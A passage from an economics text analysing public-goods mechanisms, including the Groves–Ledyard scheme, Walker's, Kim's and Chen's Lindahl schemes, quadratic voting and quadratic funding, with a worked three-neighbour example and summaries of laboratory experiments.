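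If some other feasible allocation made at least one person better off and nobody worse off, it would cost more in total at these personal prices than the current allocation. The personal prices add up to the market price, so it would also be worth more at market prices. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy could not produce the new allocation.

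This is nearly the same as the usual proof that competitive markets are efficient. It does not depend on γ being positive. Equal cost shares with no penalty would also be efficient in equilibrium, but only in the unlikely case that everyone wanted the same quantity at those shares.

### Reaching any efficient outcome

Groves and Ledyard's second theorem is the converse. Take any efficient allocation, however it divides the gains. Under fairly general conditions, including convex preferences and production, there are personal prices at which each person would choose that allocation's quantity. The proof asks each person to send the message

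quantity/n + (personal price − cost share per unit)/γ.

These messages add up to the right quantity, and each person faces their personal price for small changes in it. If everyone also has the right amount of wealth, nobody wants to send a different message.

People usually do not have the right wealth for the intended outcome, so under the theorem, the government can first redistribute goods and shares in firms. Suppose the government wants each of the three neighbours to gain 8. With γ = 1, it could take 6 from Ann and 4 from Ben and give 10 to Cat. The messages stay the same because there are no income effects. To calculate these transfers, however, the government would have to know what the good is worth to each person. If it based them on people's messages, it would change the incentives that the scheme depends on.

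The government could also change the cost shares. If it charged the three neighbours 6, 4 and 2 per unit, they would all send 1.33 and nobody would pay a penalty. The shares can depend on market prices and on other people's messages, as long as they add up to one and a person's own message cannot affect their share.

### People who lose

Cat loses at every value of γ in the table. The scheme gives her the right price for small changes, but her total tax is 18 when γ is 1, compared with 8 under Lindahl's scheme. According to *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism*, Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1979 that, under continuity assumptions, a scheme with efficient Nash equilibria can leave everyone willing to take part only if it produces Lindahl's outcome. The Groves–Ledyard taxes don't produce that outcome, so they must make some people worse off than with no scheme at all.

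Mark Walker published a scheme in 1981 that does produce Lindahl's outcome. Each person again sends one number, and the sum sets the amount of the public good. Instead of a penalty, each pays a price per unit that depends on the difference between two other people's numbers. In the example, Ann's price is 4 plus Cat's number minus Ben's, Ben's is 4 plus Ann's minus Cat's, and Cat's is 4 plus Ben's minus Ann's. In equilibrium, Ann, Ben and Cat send 2, 0 and 2 and pay 6, 4 and 2 per unit. Nobody loses in equilibrium, because anyone could send a number that brings the total to zero and pay nothing.

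### Bankruptcy and the existence of an equilibrium

The scheme's taxes can make people worse off and can even exceed what they have, which makes it harder to show that an equilibrium exists. Groves and Ledyard only partly answered this question in their 1977 paper, and returned to it in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods* (1980). They had hoped to show that an equilibrium exists whenever Lindahl's scheme has one, but this turned out to be false.

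Their counterexample has one person who does not care about the public good, while everyone else wants to spend all their money on it. Suppose each of the three neighbours has 60, the good costs 12 per unit, each pays a cost share of 4 per unit, and γ is 1. Cat only wants to keep her tax low. Her best message is 6 below Ann's and Ben's, because going any lower would add more to her penalty than it would take off her cost share. She pays a penalty of 12, and Ann and Ben receive 6 each. They can then afford 16.5 units, since 4 × 16.5 − 6 = 60. But even with her best message, Cat would owe 66 + 12 = 78, which is more than she has. The 16.5 units would cost 198 and the three neighbours have only 180 between them, so no equilibrium exists.

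An equilibrium does exist if Ann and Ben each want to keep more than 18 for other things, because Cat can then pay her bill. With γ = 3 the penalty is smaller, and keeping more than 6 is enough.

The general theorem has a similar condition. Besides the usual assumptions about markets, it requires that some private consumption remain at every efficient allocation. The required amount can be small, and it shrinks as γ grows. Groves and Ledyard also set people's cost shares in proportion to their wealth above the minimum they need, but a stronger version of the condition allows other shares. The 1977 paper had relied on the less plausible assumption that everyone eventually wants no more of the public good.

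The 1980 proof follows Debreu's for economies with only private goods. Debreu's method searches for prices and choices that nobody wants to change, but it fails if someone has no affordable choice. The 1980 proof avoids this problem by adding an imaginary rule under which bankrupt people keep their debts as small as possible and solvent people cover those debts. With this rule, the method always finds a point where nobody wants to change anything. The condition on private consumption guarantees that nobody is bankrupt at that point, so the rule never applies and the point is a true equilibrium.

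Bankruptcy seems unlikely when the government is paying for a row of street lamps, or even setting a national budget, because people do not want to spend nearly everything they have on public goods. It is much more common for someone to end up somewhat worse off, as Cat does.

### What truth means here

Groves and Ledyard write that their rules make it in people's interest to reveal their true demand, but a person's message has to match that demand only at the quantity the government supplies.

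With γ = 1, Ann's reported line puts the value to her of a little more of the good at 6.67 when there are two units and 5.33 when there are six, but the true values are 8 and 4. The three reported lines together value four units at 56, but the neighbours value them at 72. A government that took the lines literally would think the good was worth only 8 more than it cost, although the true gain is 24. If the good also had a fixed cost of 15, the government would wrongly conclude that the neighbours were better off without it. It can therefore use the messages to get the quantity right, but not to decide whether to supply the good at all. The theorems on existence and redistribution exclude such cases by assuming that production has no fixed costs.

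The scheme is compatible with Hurwicz's impossibility theorems because it achieves only this limited kind of truth. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared, he proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy no scheme can be efficient if it makes truth a dominant strategy and leaves nobody worse off for taking part. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, cite the Groves–Ledyard scheme as evidence that a weaker kind of equilibrium does allow efficiency.

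A later theorem by Hurwicz applies more directly. Even without income effects, no scheme can always balance its budget and always be efficient if each person's best message never depends on what the others send. The theorem does not rule out the Groves–Ledyard government, because people there can send only a straight-line approximation to their schedule, and the best approximation depends on the quantity, which depends on the others' messages. The neighbours' dominant strategies at γ = 3 are consistent with the theorem, which is about schemes that must work for many kinds of preferences.

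Ledyard and John Roberts proved a public-goods version of Hurwicz's 1972 result. It implies that under the Groves–Ledyard rules, a person can sometimes do better by not taking other people's messages as given. Suppose γ is 1, and Ann knows that Ben and Cat will adjust their messages to hers until neither wants to change. If she sends 2 instead of 3.33, Ben moves to 1.71 and Cat to −0.29. Output falls from 4 to 3.43 units, but Ann's gain rises from 14 to 15.14. Ben's gain falls from 12 to 8.9, and Cat's loss shrinks from 2 to about 0.5. If Ben and Cat did not react, the same message would leave Ann about 1.5 worse off.

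Groves and Ledyard accept this but point out that a trader in an ordinary market with a limited number of people can also gain by working out how his own demand affects prices, and that economists who prove markets efficient assume he does not try. The comparison is more convincing for a city than for three neighbours, who could easily notice how the others react.

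## Whether people reach the Groves–Ledyard equilibrium

Every equilibrium of the Groves–Ledyard scheme is efficient, but a person can find her equilibrium message only if she knows what the others will send. With γ = 1, Ann's best message is 3.6 minus 0.4 times the sum of Ben's and Cat's messages. She sends the equilibrium message of 3.33 only if she expects that sum to be 0.67, and Ben and Cat have to guess her message just as accurately.

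Greenberg, Mackay and Tideman (1977), in *Some limitations of the groves-ledyard optimal mechanism*, criticized the scheme in the year it appeared. They called the tax rule ingenious, but noted that it produces an efficient outcome only if everybody already faces the others' equilibrium messages. They therefore doubted that Nash equilibrium had much to do with the free-rider problem. To solve that problem, the scheme has to work as a process in which people send messages, see what happens and revise them. They thought this process had weaknesses that Clarke's scheme sometimes avoids. But Clarke's scheme does not balance the budget, so they ranked neither above the other.

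### Replies that overshoot

Suppose the three neighbours send messages in rounds. They all start with zero, and in each later round each sends the message that would have been best against the others' messages in the previous round. The table shows the sum of the messages, which sets the quantity of the good.

| γ | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 | −5 | 17.5 | −227 |
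| 1 | 0 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

When γ is 0.3, a person pays little for sending a message far from the others'. Nobody has asked for anything yet, so Ann sends 5, Ben 3.33 and Cat 1.67. Each tries to fill the whole gap alone, so together they ask for ten units instead of four. Then they all cut back at once, and their requests total −5. No government can supply a negative amount, but a rule against negative totals would not make the messages settle.

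In this example, each round multiplies the error in the total by 2(γ − 3)/(2γ + 3). The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires γ to be above 0.75. Healy's condition for groups of any size whose marginal values decline linearly gives the same threshold here.

The pattern changes again at γ = 3. Below that value, Ann lowers her message when Ben raises his, because he is already providing some of what she wants. Above it, she raises hers too, because staying close to the others matters more to her. With γ = 12, if Ben adds 1 to his message, Ann and Cat each add a third. Economists call such messages strategic complements and call a game that has them supermodular. If a supermodular game has only one equilibrium, people who reply to an average of past rounds always reach it, however many rounds they average.

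People can reach the equilibrium even when γ is 0.75 or lower if they adjust more gradually. If the neighbours reply to the average of the last two rounds instead of the latest one, or move only halfway towards their best reply each time, their messages settle at any positive γ. Jasmina Arifovic and Ledyard simulated the scheme with artificial players that learn from experience. According to Page and Tassier (2008), in *On the Existence and Stability of Inefficient Boundary Equilibria in the Groves Ledyard Mechanism*, these simulations show that players can control the overshooting by moderating their responses.

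### Why a bigger penalty is not always better

A very large γ creates a different problem. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, point out that as γ grows without limit, a person's best reply is to copy the average of the others' last messages. Everyone then drifts towards the average of the opening messages, and the quantity depends little on what people want. With γ = 100 in the table, the neighbours have covered barely a third of the distance to four units after ten rounds.

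Rounding makes this worse. Forms and computer screens usually accept only certain numbers, whereas in the theory people can send any number. Swarthout and Walker (2009), in *Discrete implementation of the Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, give an example in which this restriction turns a single efficient equilibrium into a great many equilibria, many of them far from efficient.

The three neighbours face the same difficulty if they may send only whole numbers and γ is 12. There are then two equilibria, and neither gives them four units. In one, everybody sends 1 and they get three units. In the other, everybody sends 2 and they get six. Cat loses 6 when there are six units, but if she sent 1 instead of 2, she would pay a penalty of 4 and lose 6.5 in all. With γ = 100, even everybody sending zero is an equilibrium.

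### Large groups

Muench and Walker (1983), in *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?*, constructed an example suggesting that people could never reach the equilibrium in a very large economy. They did not dispute that an equilibrium exists or that it is efficient.

Overshooting is one way this can happen. Suppose the town has 300 people, a third each with Ann's, Ben's and Cat's values, and a unit costs 4 per head. With γ = 1, if the total is one unit short, each person adds about half a unit, so in the next round the town asks for about 149 units too many.

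The messages settle only if everyone moves less than about 1.3% of the way to their best reply in each round, or averages over at least 150 rounds. The government could instead raise γ to about 150, because the γ needed is roughly half the number of people. A higher γ need not make anyone's tax heavy. With γ = 300, everybody's tax is within a cent of an equal share of the cost, because people's messages hardly differ.

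The government has to choose γ with some care, however, because the right value depends on how fast people's marginal values fall, which the government may not know. If γ is much too low, the messages swing wildly, and if it is much too high, they barely move.

### Many equilibria when income matters

So far each neighbour has valued the good the same whatever their tax. In that case, the scheme has only one equilibrium if people can send any number. Theodore Bergstrom, Carl Simon and Charles Titus proved in 1983 that it can have many if people value the good more when they have more money.

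Suppose the three neighbours are identical. Each starts with 40, and their marginal value for the good is a third of the money they have left, minus y. The efficient quantity is again four units. With γ = 1, one equilibrium has each neighbour sending 1.33, paying 16 and keeping 24. Another equilibrium also provides four units but divides the cost very differently.

| | Two of the neighbours, each | The third neighbour |
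|---|---|---|
| Message | 3.33 | −2.67 |
| Tax | 10 | 28 |
| Money left | 30 | 12 |
| Marginal value of the good | 6 | 0 |
| Price of a small increase | 6 | 0 |

The third neighbour sends a message far from the other two and pays each of those neighbours 6 in penalties. This makes the pair richer, so they value the good more and send high messages. The third neighbour is poorer, values the good less and sends a low message. Each is doing the best they can, given what the others send.

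Any one of the neighbours could be the odd one out, so there are three equilibria of this kind. In general there is one for every group that contains more than half of the people but not all of them. With 31 people, there are more than a billion. All of them are efficient, but people would have to settle on the same one, and they would disagree about which because the majority gains at the minority's expense.

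Page and Tassier studied whether people would reach these equilibria if everyone kept adjusting their message in the direction that made them better off. They found that the equal equilibrium is stable, meaning that people return to it after a small disturbance. The value and cost of the good push the total towards the efficient quantity but don't affect the differences between people's messages, which the penalty reduces without changing the total.

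The lopsided equilibria are unstable. If the gap between the messages narrows a little, it keeps narrowing until everybody sends the same number. If it widens a little, the third neighbour pays more, becomes poorer and sends an even lower message, while the other two send higher ones. If nothing limits the messages, they keep moving apart.

A real scheme would limit the messages people can send, and that creates new equilibria at the edge of the permitted range. Suppose the lowest permitted message is −3.5. The third neighbour sends −3.5 and would go lower if they could, and the others each send 3.87. The neighbours get 4.24 units, which is too many, and the third pays 35 of their 40. Page and Tassier show that such equilibria are stable but inefficient. They also note that those who send the high message are better off than in the equal equilibrium, so they have a reason to steer the group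 there.

Groves and Ledyard's theorem is still correct, but it covers only people whose preferred message is inside the permitted range.

Page and Tassier identify several conditions that remove the unwanted equilibria:

- **No income effects.** If a person's tax does not change what the good is worth to them, only the equal equilibrium remains for identical people.
- **Tighter limits on messages.** If the lowest permitted message were −2, the third neighbour would want to raise theirs, and the group would return to the equal equilibrium.
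- **A larger γ.** In the example, the third neighbour could not afford the tax in the lopsided equilibrium if γ were above 2. Above 3.5, a low message would be a bad choice even for someone who could borrow the money.

The proofs mostly assume that people have identical tastes and wealth, but Page and Tassier argue that this matters little. Although the equal equilibrium is stable, the artificial players in their computer simulations reached it only when Page and Tassier carefully tuned how fast the players learned and where they started. Otherwise, the players kept ending up at the edge of the message range. Whether human players would do the same is unknown, since the main laboratory experiments ruled out income effects.

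### Schemes that reach Lindahl's prices

In the equilibrium of Walker's 1981 scheme, everyone pays the Lindahl price, so people like Cat avoid the losses that the Groves–Ledyard scheme can impose. Hurwicz published a scheme with the same property in 1979.

Both schemes turned out to be unstable. The reason is easy to see in Walker's, where each person's price depends on the difference between two other people's numbers. Working out the best replies in the example gives three simple rules:

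- Ann should send 6 minus twice Cat's number.
- Ben should send 4 minus twice Ann's number.
- Cat should send 2 minus twice Ben's number.

At the equilibrium of 2, 0 and 2, all three rules hold. But if Cat sends 2.1 by mistake, Ann replies with 1.8, Ben then sends 0.4 and Cat sends 1.2. The error doubles each time it passes from one neighbour to the next. Averaging over past rounds may not help. Healy found that in a five-person version, messages failed to settle when people averaged over any number of rounds from one to ten.

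Taesung Kim showed in 1987 that every scheme whose Nash equilibria are Lindahl outcomes must be unstable in some circumstances. A designer who wants stability therefore has to restrict the preferences people may have. In 1993 Kim published a scheme that is stable if there are no income effects.

Under Kim's scheme, each person sends a request and also predicts the total. The requests again add up to the quantity. A person's price per unit starts at an equal share of the cost. It falls by the sum of the others' requests and rises by the sum of their predictions, divided by the number of people. Each person also pays half the square of the error in their own prediction. In the example, the neighbours request 3.33, 1.33 and −0.67 in equilibrium and all predict 4. Ann's price is then

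4 − (1.33 − 0.67) + (4 + 4)/3 = 6.

Kim proved that people reach the equilibrium from any starting point if they adjust gradually. They may not reach it if they jump straight to their best reply. In the example, such jumps make the errors grow by about 15% a round, but the errors shrink if marginal values fall twice as fast.

Yan Chen published a more general version in 2002. It lets the designer choose how strongly requests and predictions affect the price, and it charges people for errors in others' predictions as well as their own. With suitable settings the game is supermodular, so play should converge even if people adjust in quite different ways. In 2013 Matthew Van Essen proposed a simpler supermodular scheme with Lindahl outcomes.

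Kim's and Chen's schemes are more stable, but they balance the budget only if everybody predicts the total correctly. Suppose the neighbours get four units, which cost 48, but all three predicted five. Kim's taxes then collect 9.5 too much, and Chen's collect 193.5 too much with the settings that a later experiment used.

| Scheme | What each person sends | Lindahl prices in equilibrium | Budget balances | Messages settle |
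|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves–Ledyard | one number | no | always | if γ is large enough or people adjust cautiously |
| Walker | one number | yes | always | no |
| Kim | request and prediction | yes | in equilibrium | if people adjust gradually |
| Chen | request and prediction | yes | in equilibrium | with suitable settings |

### Testing the Groves–Ledyard scheme

Vernon Smith ran the first experiments on a scheme of this kind, published in 1979. Groups of five and eight people used a simplified tax, with γ = 1, that balanced the budget only in equilibrium. Ronald Harstad and Michael Marrese followed with groups of three, and then tested the complete scheme with γ = 0.67 for three people and γ = 3 for four.

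Chen and Plott saw two problems with this work. In the tests of the complete scheme, group size changed together with γ, so nobody could separate their effects. And people earned money only if the whole group agreed on the result, so they could bluff in their early messages without losing money.

Chen and Plott therefore paid people for every round. Four groups of five students at the California Institute of Technology chose whole numbers from −2 to 6, using payoff tables. Each unit cost 5, and the efficient quantity was five units. One player in each group disliked the good, while others valued it highly. Each group played 25 rounds with γ = 100 and 25 or 26 with γ = 1, and two groups started with γ = 100.

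| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Average quantity | 4.70 | 4.91 |
| Rounds with the efficient quantity | 28% | 47% |
| Equilibrium messages | 38% | 80% |
| Best replies to the previous round | 40% | 80% |
| Best replies to the average of all earlier rounds | 52% | 81% |

With γ = 100, all 20 players sent their equilibrium message more often than any other message. With γ = 1, only half did, partly because mistakes reduced their earnings only a little. For example, when the other players' messages added up to between 3 and 5, the player who disliked the good earned the same rounded amount from sending −2 as from sending the equilibrium message, −1.

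Some players sent extreme messages when γ = 1. In one group, the player who disliked the good sent −2, the lowest number allowed, in 96% of rounds. Another player in the group, whose equilibrium message was 3, sent 5 or 6 in 84% of rounds. Efficiency still averaged above 90%, because the high and low messages partly cancelled out and the penalties only moved money within the group, but individual players could lose a lot.

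With these values and γ = 1, replying only to the last round would have increased any error in the total by about 40% every round. The figures in the table suggest that people limited this growth by taking more of the past into account.

The result for γ = 100 is more impressive than it looks, because with whole-number messages it would also have been an equilibrium for everyone to send 0 or for everyone to send 2. The players settled on 1, which gave them the efficient quantity. They might have had more trouble if that quantity had not divided evenly among the five of them.

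Yan Chen and Fang-Fang Tang published a larger comparison in 1998, in which seven groups played 100 rounds under each scheme. The Groves–Ledyard scheme with γ = 100 did best, followed by the same scheme with γ = 1, and then Walker's. This order held for efficiency, for how close the group came to the right quantity and for how stable the messages were, and the differences were statistically significant.

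Chen and Tang attribute the results to two features of the schemes. The first is that a high γ makes it expensive to stray from the equilibrium message, which gives people a reason to learn it. The second is how much one person's mistake affects others. Under the Groves–Ledyard scheme, people respond to the average of the others' messages, so a mistake matters less in a larger group. Under Walker's scheme, it directly changes the prices that particular people face.

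Healy's groups of five played the Groves–Ledyard scheme for 50 rounds, again with γ = 100. For their values, a γ above 30 is enough to make best replies converge, and a γ above 80 makes the game supermodular. The messages quickly came close to equilibrium, and the scheme was the second most efficient of the five Healy tested, after the Clarke tax.

Healy also tested equal cost shares without the penalty, which shows what the penalty contributes. Each person preferred a different quantity, from three to seven units, and the player who wanted the most could keep adding to the total. Groups got too much of the good, as the theory predicts, and their messages did not settle.

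Walker's scheme also failed to settle. The quantity it produced was often close to the efficient one on average, but varied so much from round to round that people benefited little. In 38 of the 50 rounds, efficiency was not significantly higher than with no scheme, and in four it was significantly lower. At the scheme's equilibrium nobody loses by taking part, but that guarantee doesn't help a group that never reaches the equilibrium.

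### Testing the Lindahl schemes

*Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012) compared Walker's scheme with Kim's and Chen's. Nine groups of three students at the University of Arizona played 40 rounds under each scheme. Players knew only their own values. After each round they saw everybody's messages, and they could use a calculator to work out what other messages would have earned them.

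The efficient quantity was nine units, which gave the group a total gain of 243. The Lindahl taxes were 36, −18 and 90. One player would have preferred fewer than nine units, so the scheme was supposed to pay that player. The table shows averages for the last 20 rounds.

| | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain, before any budget imbalance | 26% | 77% | 78% |
| Distance of a person's tax from the Lindahl tax | 97 | 30 | 408 |
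| People worse off than with no scheme | about 30% | about 5% | about 40% |
| Size of the budget surplus or deficit | 0 | 48 | 971 |

Requests under Chen's scheme came closest to equilibrium, as the theory predicts. But its budget imbalance was about five times the gain from the good. The typical imbalance was 465, and the largest was 16,248. Under Kim's scheme, the imbalance was about a quarter of the gain. If the imbalance counts as a loss, Kim's scheme gave people about 57% of the possible gain, Walker's gave them 26%, and Chen's made them much worse off.

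The size of Chen's imbalances follows from how the scheme works. With nine units and the settings in this experiment, the taxes collect about 400 too much if all three players predict one unit too many. That is more than the public good could ever be worth to them, net of its cost. Kim's scheme collects about 20 too much for the same mistake.

Van Essen and colleagues tried the lowest settings that still made Chen's game supermodular. The quantity was further from the efficient level than before, and the imbalance still exceeded the largest possible gain 68% of the time. No one in these experiments consistently reached the Lindahl taxes, even under Kim's scheme.

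A high γ in the Groves–Ledyard scheme also works by making errors expensive, but the money stays in the group, whereas Chen's scheme takes money out of the group or brings it in from outside. The Groves–Ledyard scheme therefore looks safer for a government that cannot wait for people to reach equilibrium, although no experiment has yet compared it directly with Kim's and Chen's.

More recent experiments have also tested schemes based on other principles. The paper that introduced the minimum approval mechanism reports that the mechanism achieves the efficient quantity in theory and in the laboratory.

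### Practice that a government cannot offer

The successful groups made the same decision with the same partners for 25 to 100 rounds, while their values and the cost stayed fixed. A town that sets its park budget once a year would need 25 years to complete 25 rounds, and its residents and their tastes would change in that time.

The government could hold practice rounds that do not count, and supply the good only when the messages had settled. But this brings back the problem that Chen and Plott found in the earlier experiments, since people can send misleading messages without consequence until the last round. If every round counts, people lose money on the mistakes they make while learning. Ann might also send a low message for several rounds to get Ben and Cat to raise theirs, and she gains from this when γ is 1 and they adjust to her.

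## Quadratic prices and uses outside the laboratory

In the three-person example, each neighbour pays a Clarke tax on top of their cost share, equal to the square of the number of units by which their report changes output. Ann's report raises output from three units to four, so her tax is 1. If the assigned prices were 2, 4 and 6, Ben and Cat would choose two units without her. Her report would then change output by two units, and her tax would be 4.

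The tax is quadratic because it is the area of a triangle in Tideman and Tullock's diagram. Ben's and Cat's marginal values each fall by 1 per unit, so Ann's derived price rises by 2 per unit. If she changes output by d units, the triangle is d wide and 2d high, and its area is d². In other groups with straight-line schedules, the tax is d² times a constant.

A government could charge this squared price without collecting any schedules. It would propose a quantity and let each neighbour ask for a change, up or down, at a price equal to the square of the change. Everyone would also pay 4 per unit of the final quantity. If the government proposes four units, Ann asks for one more, Cat asks for one fewer and Ben asks for no change. The requests cancel out only at this proposal, and Ann and Cat are each charged 1 for their request, the same as their Clarke tax. The Groves–Ledyard penalty is also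 a square, and later schemes use the same idea for other kinds of decision.

### Influence points

In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed charging quadratic prices in points instead of money. In the procedure, as Tideman and Plassmann describe it in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (2016), the government proposes quantities of several public goods and gives every citizen the same number of influence points to divide among them. A citizen can raise or lower the quantity of a good by the square root of the points spent on it. The government adds up the changes, proposes new quantities and repeats the process until the requested changes cancel out.

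Under Hylland and Zeckhauser's rule, a voter's influence over a good is the square root of the points spent on it, which gives people a reason to spread their points. If influence grew in proportion to points, most voters would do best to spend everything on one good. With the square root, 100 points buy 10 units of influence over one good, or 8 over one good and 6 over another. Someone who would gain 4 from a little more of the first good and 3 from a little more of the second does best with 8 and 6, because their ratio matches that of the gains.

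The result is efficient in points but not usually in money. Suppose that, after paying their cost shares, Ann would gain 3 from another street lamp and 4 from another bench, while Ben would lose 6 and 8. With 100 points each, Ann asks for 6 more lamps and 8 more benches, and Ben asks for 6 and 8 fewer. The requests cancel out, so the quantities don't change, although Ben would gain more from a reduction than Ann would lose. A point is worth twice as much money to Ben as to Ann, and the government has no way of knowing this.

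Rich and poor citizens have the same influence under this scheme, which many people would consider an advantage. If citizens could sell their points, wealth would affect influence again.

### Quadratic voting

In *Quadratic Vote Buying*, Weyl (2013) applied Hylland and Zeckhauser's idea to a choice between two options, with money instead of points. People buy as many votes as they like, including fractions of a vote, and pay the square of the number they buy. The side with more votes wins.

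Suppose everyone believes that an extra vote has a one in ten chance of changing the result. That vote is worth $2 to someone who would pay $20 to get their way, and $6 to someone who would pay $60. Since the marginal price of votes in dollars is twice the number already bought, the first person buys one vote and the second buys three. If two people would each pay $20 for a project and a third would pay $60 to stop it, the project loses by two votes to three. This is efficient, although a majority wanted the project.

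The two supporters pay $1 each and the opponent pays $9. The government splits each person's payment equally between the other two, so each supporter ends up $4 ahead and the opponent $8 behind. This balances the budget, and nobody can affect their own refund.

Tideman and Plassmann relate quadratic voting to the Clarke tax. In a large group, each extra dollar that a person claims has about the same tiny chance of deciding the result, so the Clarke tax they can expect to pay grows with the square of their claim. A government would have to know that chance to charge exactly the expected tax. Quadratic voting doesn't require this knowledge, because the right side wins as long as people report in proportion to their true values.

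This reasoning assumes that everyone has the same chance of being decisive, which is not quite true. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, showed that the expected loss from wrong decisions still becomes a negligible share of what is at stake as the group grows. They assume that people's values are independent, that everybody knows how likely each value is, and that there are no income effects.

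In a close contest, people buy votes roughly in proportion to their values. The equilibrium is different if most of the value is clearly on one side. Suppose a project is popular and its strongest possible opponent would pay $100 to stop it. The supporters then buy about ten votes in total, whether there are a thousand of them or a million. If they bought fewer, many opponents would find it worthwhile to outvote them. If they bought many more, nobody could threaten the result and the supporters would have no reason to pay. A very strong opponent may still exist and overturn the decision, but the chance of this is small and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the group.

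In a city of a million people, a typical resident would buy about a hundred-thousandth of a vote. Eleven opponents who each bought one vote to make a point could outvote everyone else for a total of $11. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if people calculate as carefully as it assumes, but each person has almost nothing to gain from doing so.

Quadratic pricing also makes influence cheaper for people who can divide their votes among several people or false names. One person pays $100 for ten votes, but ten people buying one vote each pay $10 in total. Someone with 100 false names could buy a tenth of a vote under each and pay $1. Two people who collude gain less than they can under the Clarke tax, where a pair can sometimes get their way for nothing. If two supporters with equal values each vote to maximize their joint benefit, each buys twice as many votes and pays four times as much.

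Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, study a version for more than two options. People pay the rest of the group to express support for or opposition to each option.

### Quadratic funding

Quadratic voting needs a fixed list of decisions. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) describes a scheme in which anybody can propose a project and people can support whichever ones they like. The paper calls it quadratic finance, but it is now better known as quadratic funding. People contribute money to a project, and a sponsor tops up the total to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions.

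If Ann, Ben and Cat contribute $12, $5.33 and $1.33, the square roots are about 3.46, 2.31 and 1.15. They add up to 6.93, which squared is 48, enough for four units.

| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 12 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 18.67 |
| Extra funding from one more dollar | 2 | 3 | 6 | |
| Value of one more dollar of funding | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Value of four units minus contribution | 20 | 18.67 | 14.67 | 53.33 |

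One more dollar from Ann raises the funding by about $2, because the sum of the square roots of the contributions is twice her own square root. At four units, she would pay $6 for another unit that costs $12, so each dollar of funding is worth 50 cents to her. Her extra dollar therefore brings her about $1 of benefit, and she has no reason to give more or less. The same is true of Ben and Cat.

The general proof follows the same steps. Each contributor gives until the value to them of another dollar of funding equals the square root of their contribution divided by the sum of the square roots of all contributions. These fractions add up to 1, so in equilibrium another dollar of funding is worth one dollar to the whole group, which is the Samuelson condition.

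The contributions come to 18.67, so the sponsor has to add 29.33. If the money comes from outside, all three neighbours gain. Even if the government raised it through an equal tax of 9.78 each, Ann would gain 10.22, Ben 8.89 and Cat 4.89.

But people may give less if they know that they will pay for the subsidy. If each neighbour takes into account that a third of any extra subsidy will come from their own taxes, contributions fall until the neighbours get only 4/3 units, the same amount as under the Lindahl government when all three understated their values. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show that, in large groups, people may stop contributing when one more unit of the good would still be worth twice its cost. They expect the problem to matter less when a philanthropist pays, or when each project benefits only a few people.

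The scheme also doesn't make any contribution a dominant strategy. If Ann expects Ben and Cat to give nothing, she gives nothing, because she would have to pay $12 for a unit worth at most $10 to her. It is therefore an equilibrium for all three to give nothing, but the equilibrium is fragile, because even a tiny gift from one of them gives the others a reason to contribute.

### Matching on a limited budget

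Governments already match private contributions at flat rates. Buterin and colleagues mention New York City, which in 2018 added $6 for every dollar given to a candidate for city office, on contributions up to $175. At that rate, Ann would buy more than eight units, more than twice the efficient quantity of four. A dollar-for-dollar match would lead her to buy exactly four, with Ben and Cat giving nothing, but the government would have to know her values to choose that rate. Quadratic funding sets each person's match from the contributions themselves, so an extra dollar from Ann attracts one more dollar from the sponsor, one from Ben attracts two, and one from Cat attracts five.

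No sponsor has unlimited money, so Buterin and colleagues also propose a reduced version:

funding = α × (sum of square roots)² + (1 − α) × sum of contributions.

The sponsor chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, to fit the budget. In a large group, people stop contributing when the good's marginal value is about 1/α times its marginal cost. Funding then falls short of the optimum, but by about the same proportion for every project, so the limited money still goes to roughly the right projects.

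*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines how much efficiency is lost when the budget is limited. In the example, the loss is fairly mild. With α at one half, the neighbours get about 2.15 units, the sponsor pays about 11.7 instead of 29.33, and the total gain after the subsidy drops from 24 to about 18.9.

### False names and collusion

A dishonest person can profit from quadratic funding by setting up a project that just pays them back and contributing to it under several names. Under the full formula, giving $1 under each of two names brings in $4. Buterin and colleagues consider a person with 20 names and a sponsor who has set α at 0.1, and calculate that giving $1 under each name brings in $40. The correct figure is $58, because the formula also passes on nine-tenths of the contributions. For the same reason, the fraud is profitable with as few as two names,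 not only with more than ten, as they suggest.

A group of real people can do the same thing. If 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project and divide the proceeds, each gets back more than $10,000. But a member who secretly gives nothing ends up about $800 better off than one who pays, so the group may fall apart. Public contributions weaken this protection against collusion, because members can check on each other.

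Buterin and colleagues think the scheme cannot work without a reliable way to verify identities. They also suggest auditing small groups that receive large sums, and perhaps letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. They regard collusion as the harder problem, because the scheme is meant to strengthen communities but works only if their members do not coordinate too well.

### Trials of the Clarke tax and of stated values

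In the early 1980s, Tideman had student fraternities use the Clarke tax for their own decisions. Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, reports that groups of 10 to 60 people found it time-consuming but not otherwise difficult. The outcome differed from majority rule in about a tenth of cases. These differences added 2.25% of the net benefit that efficient decisions would have produced in every case, while the Clarke taxes took 3.04%. If the groups lost the tax money, majority rule would have left their members slightly better off.

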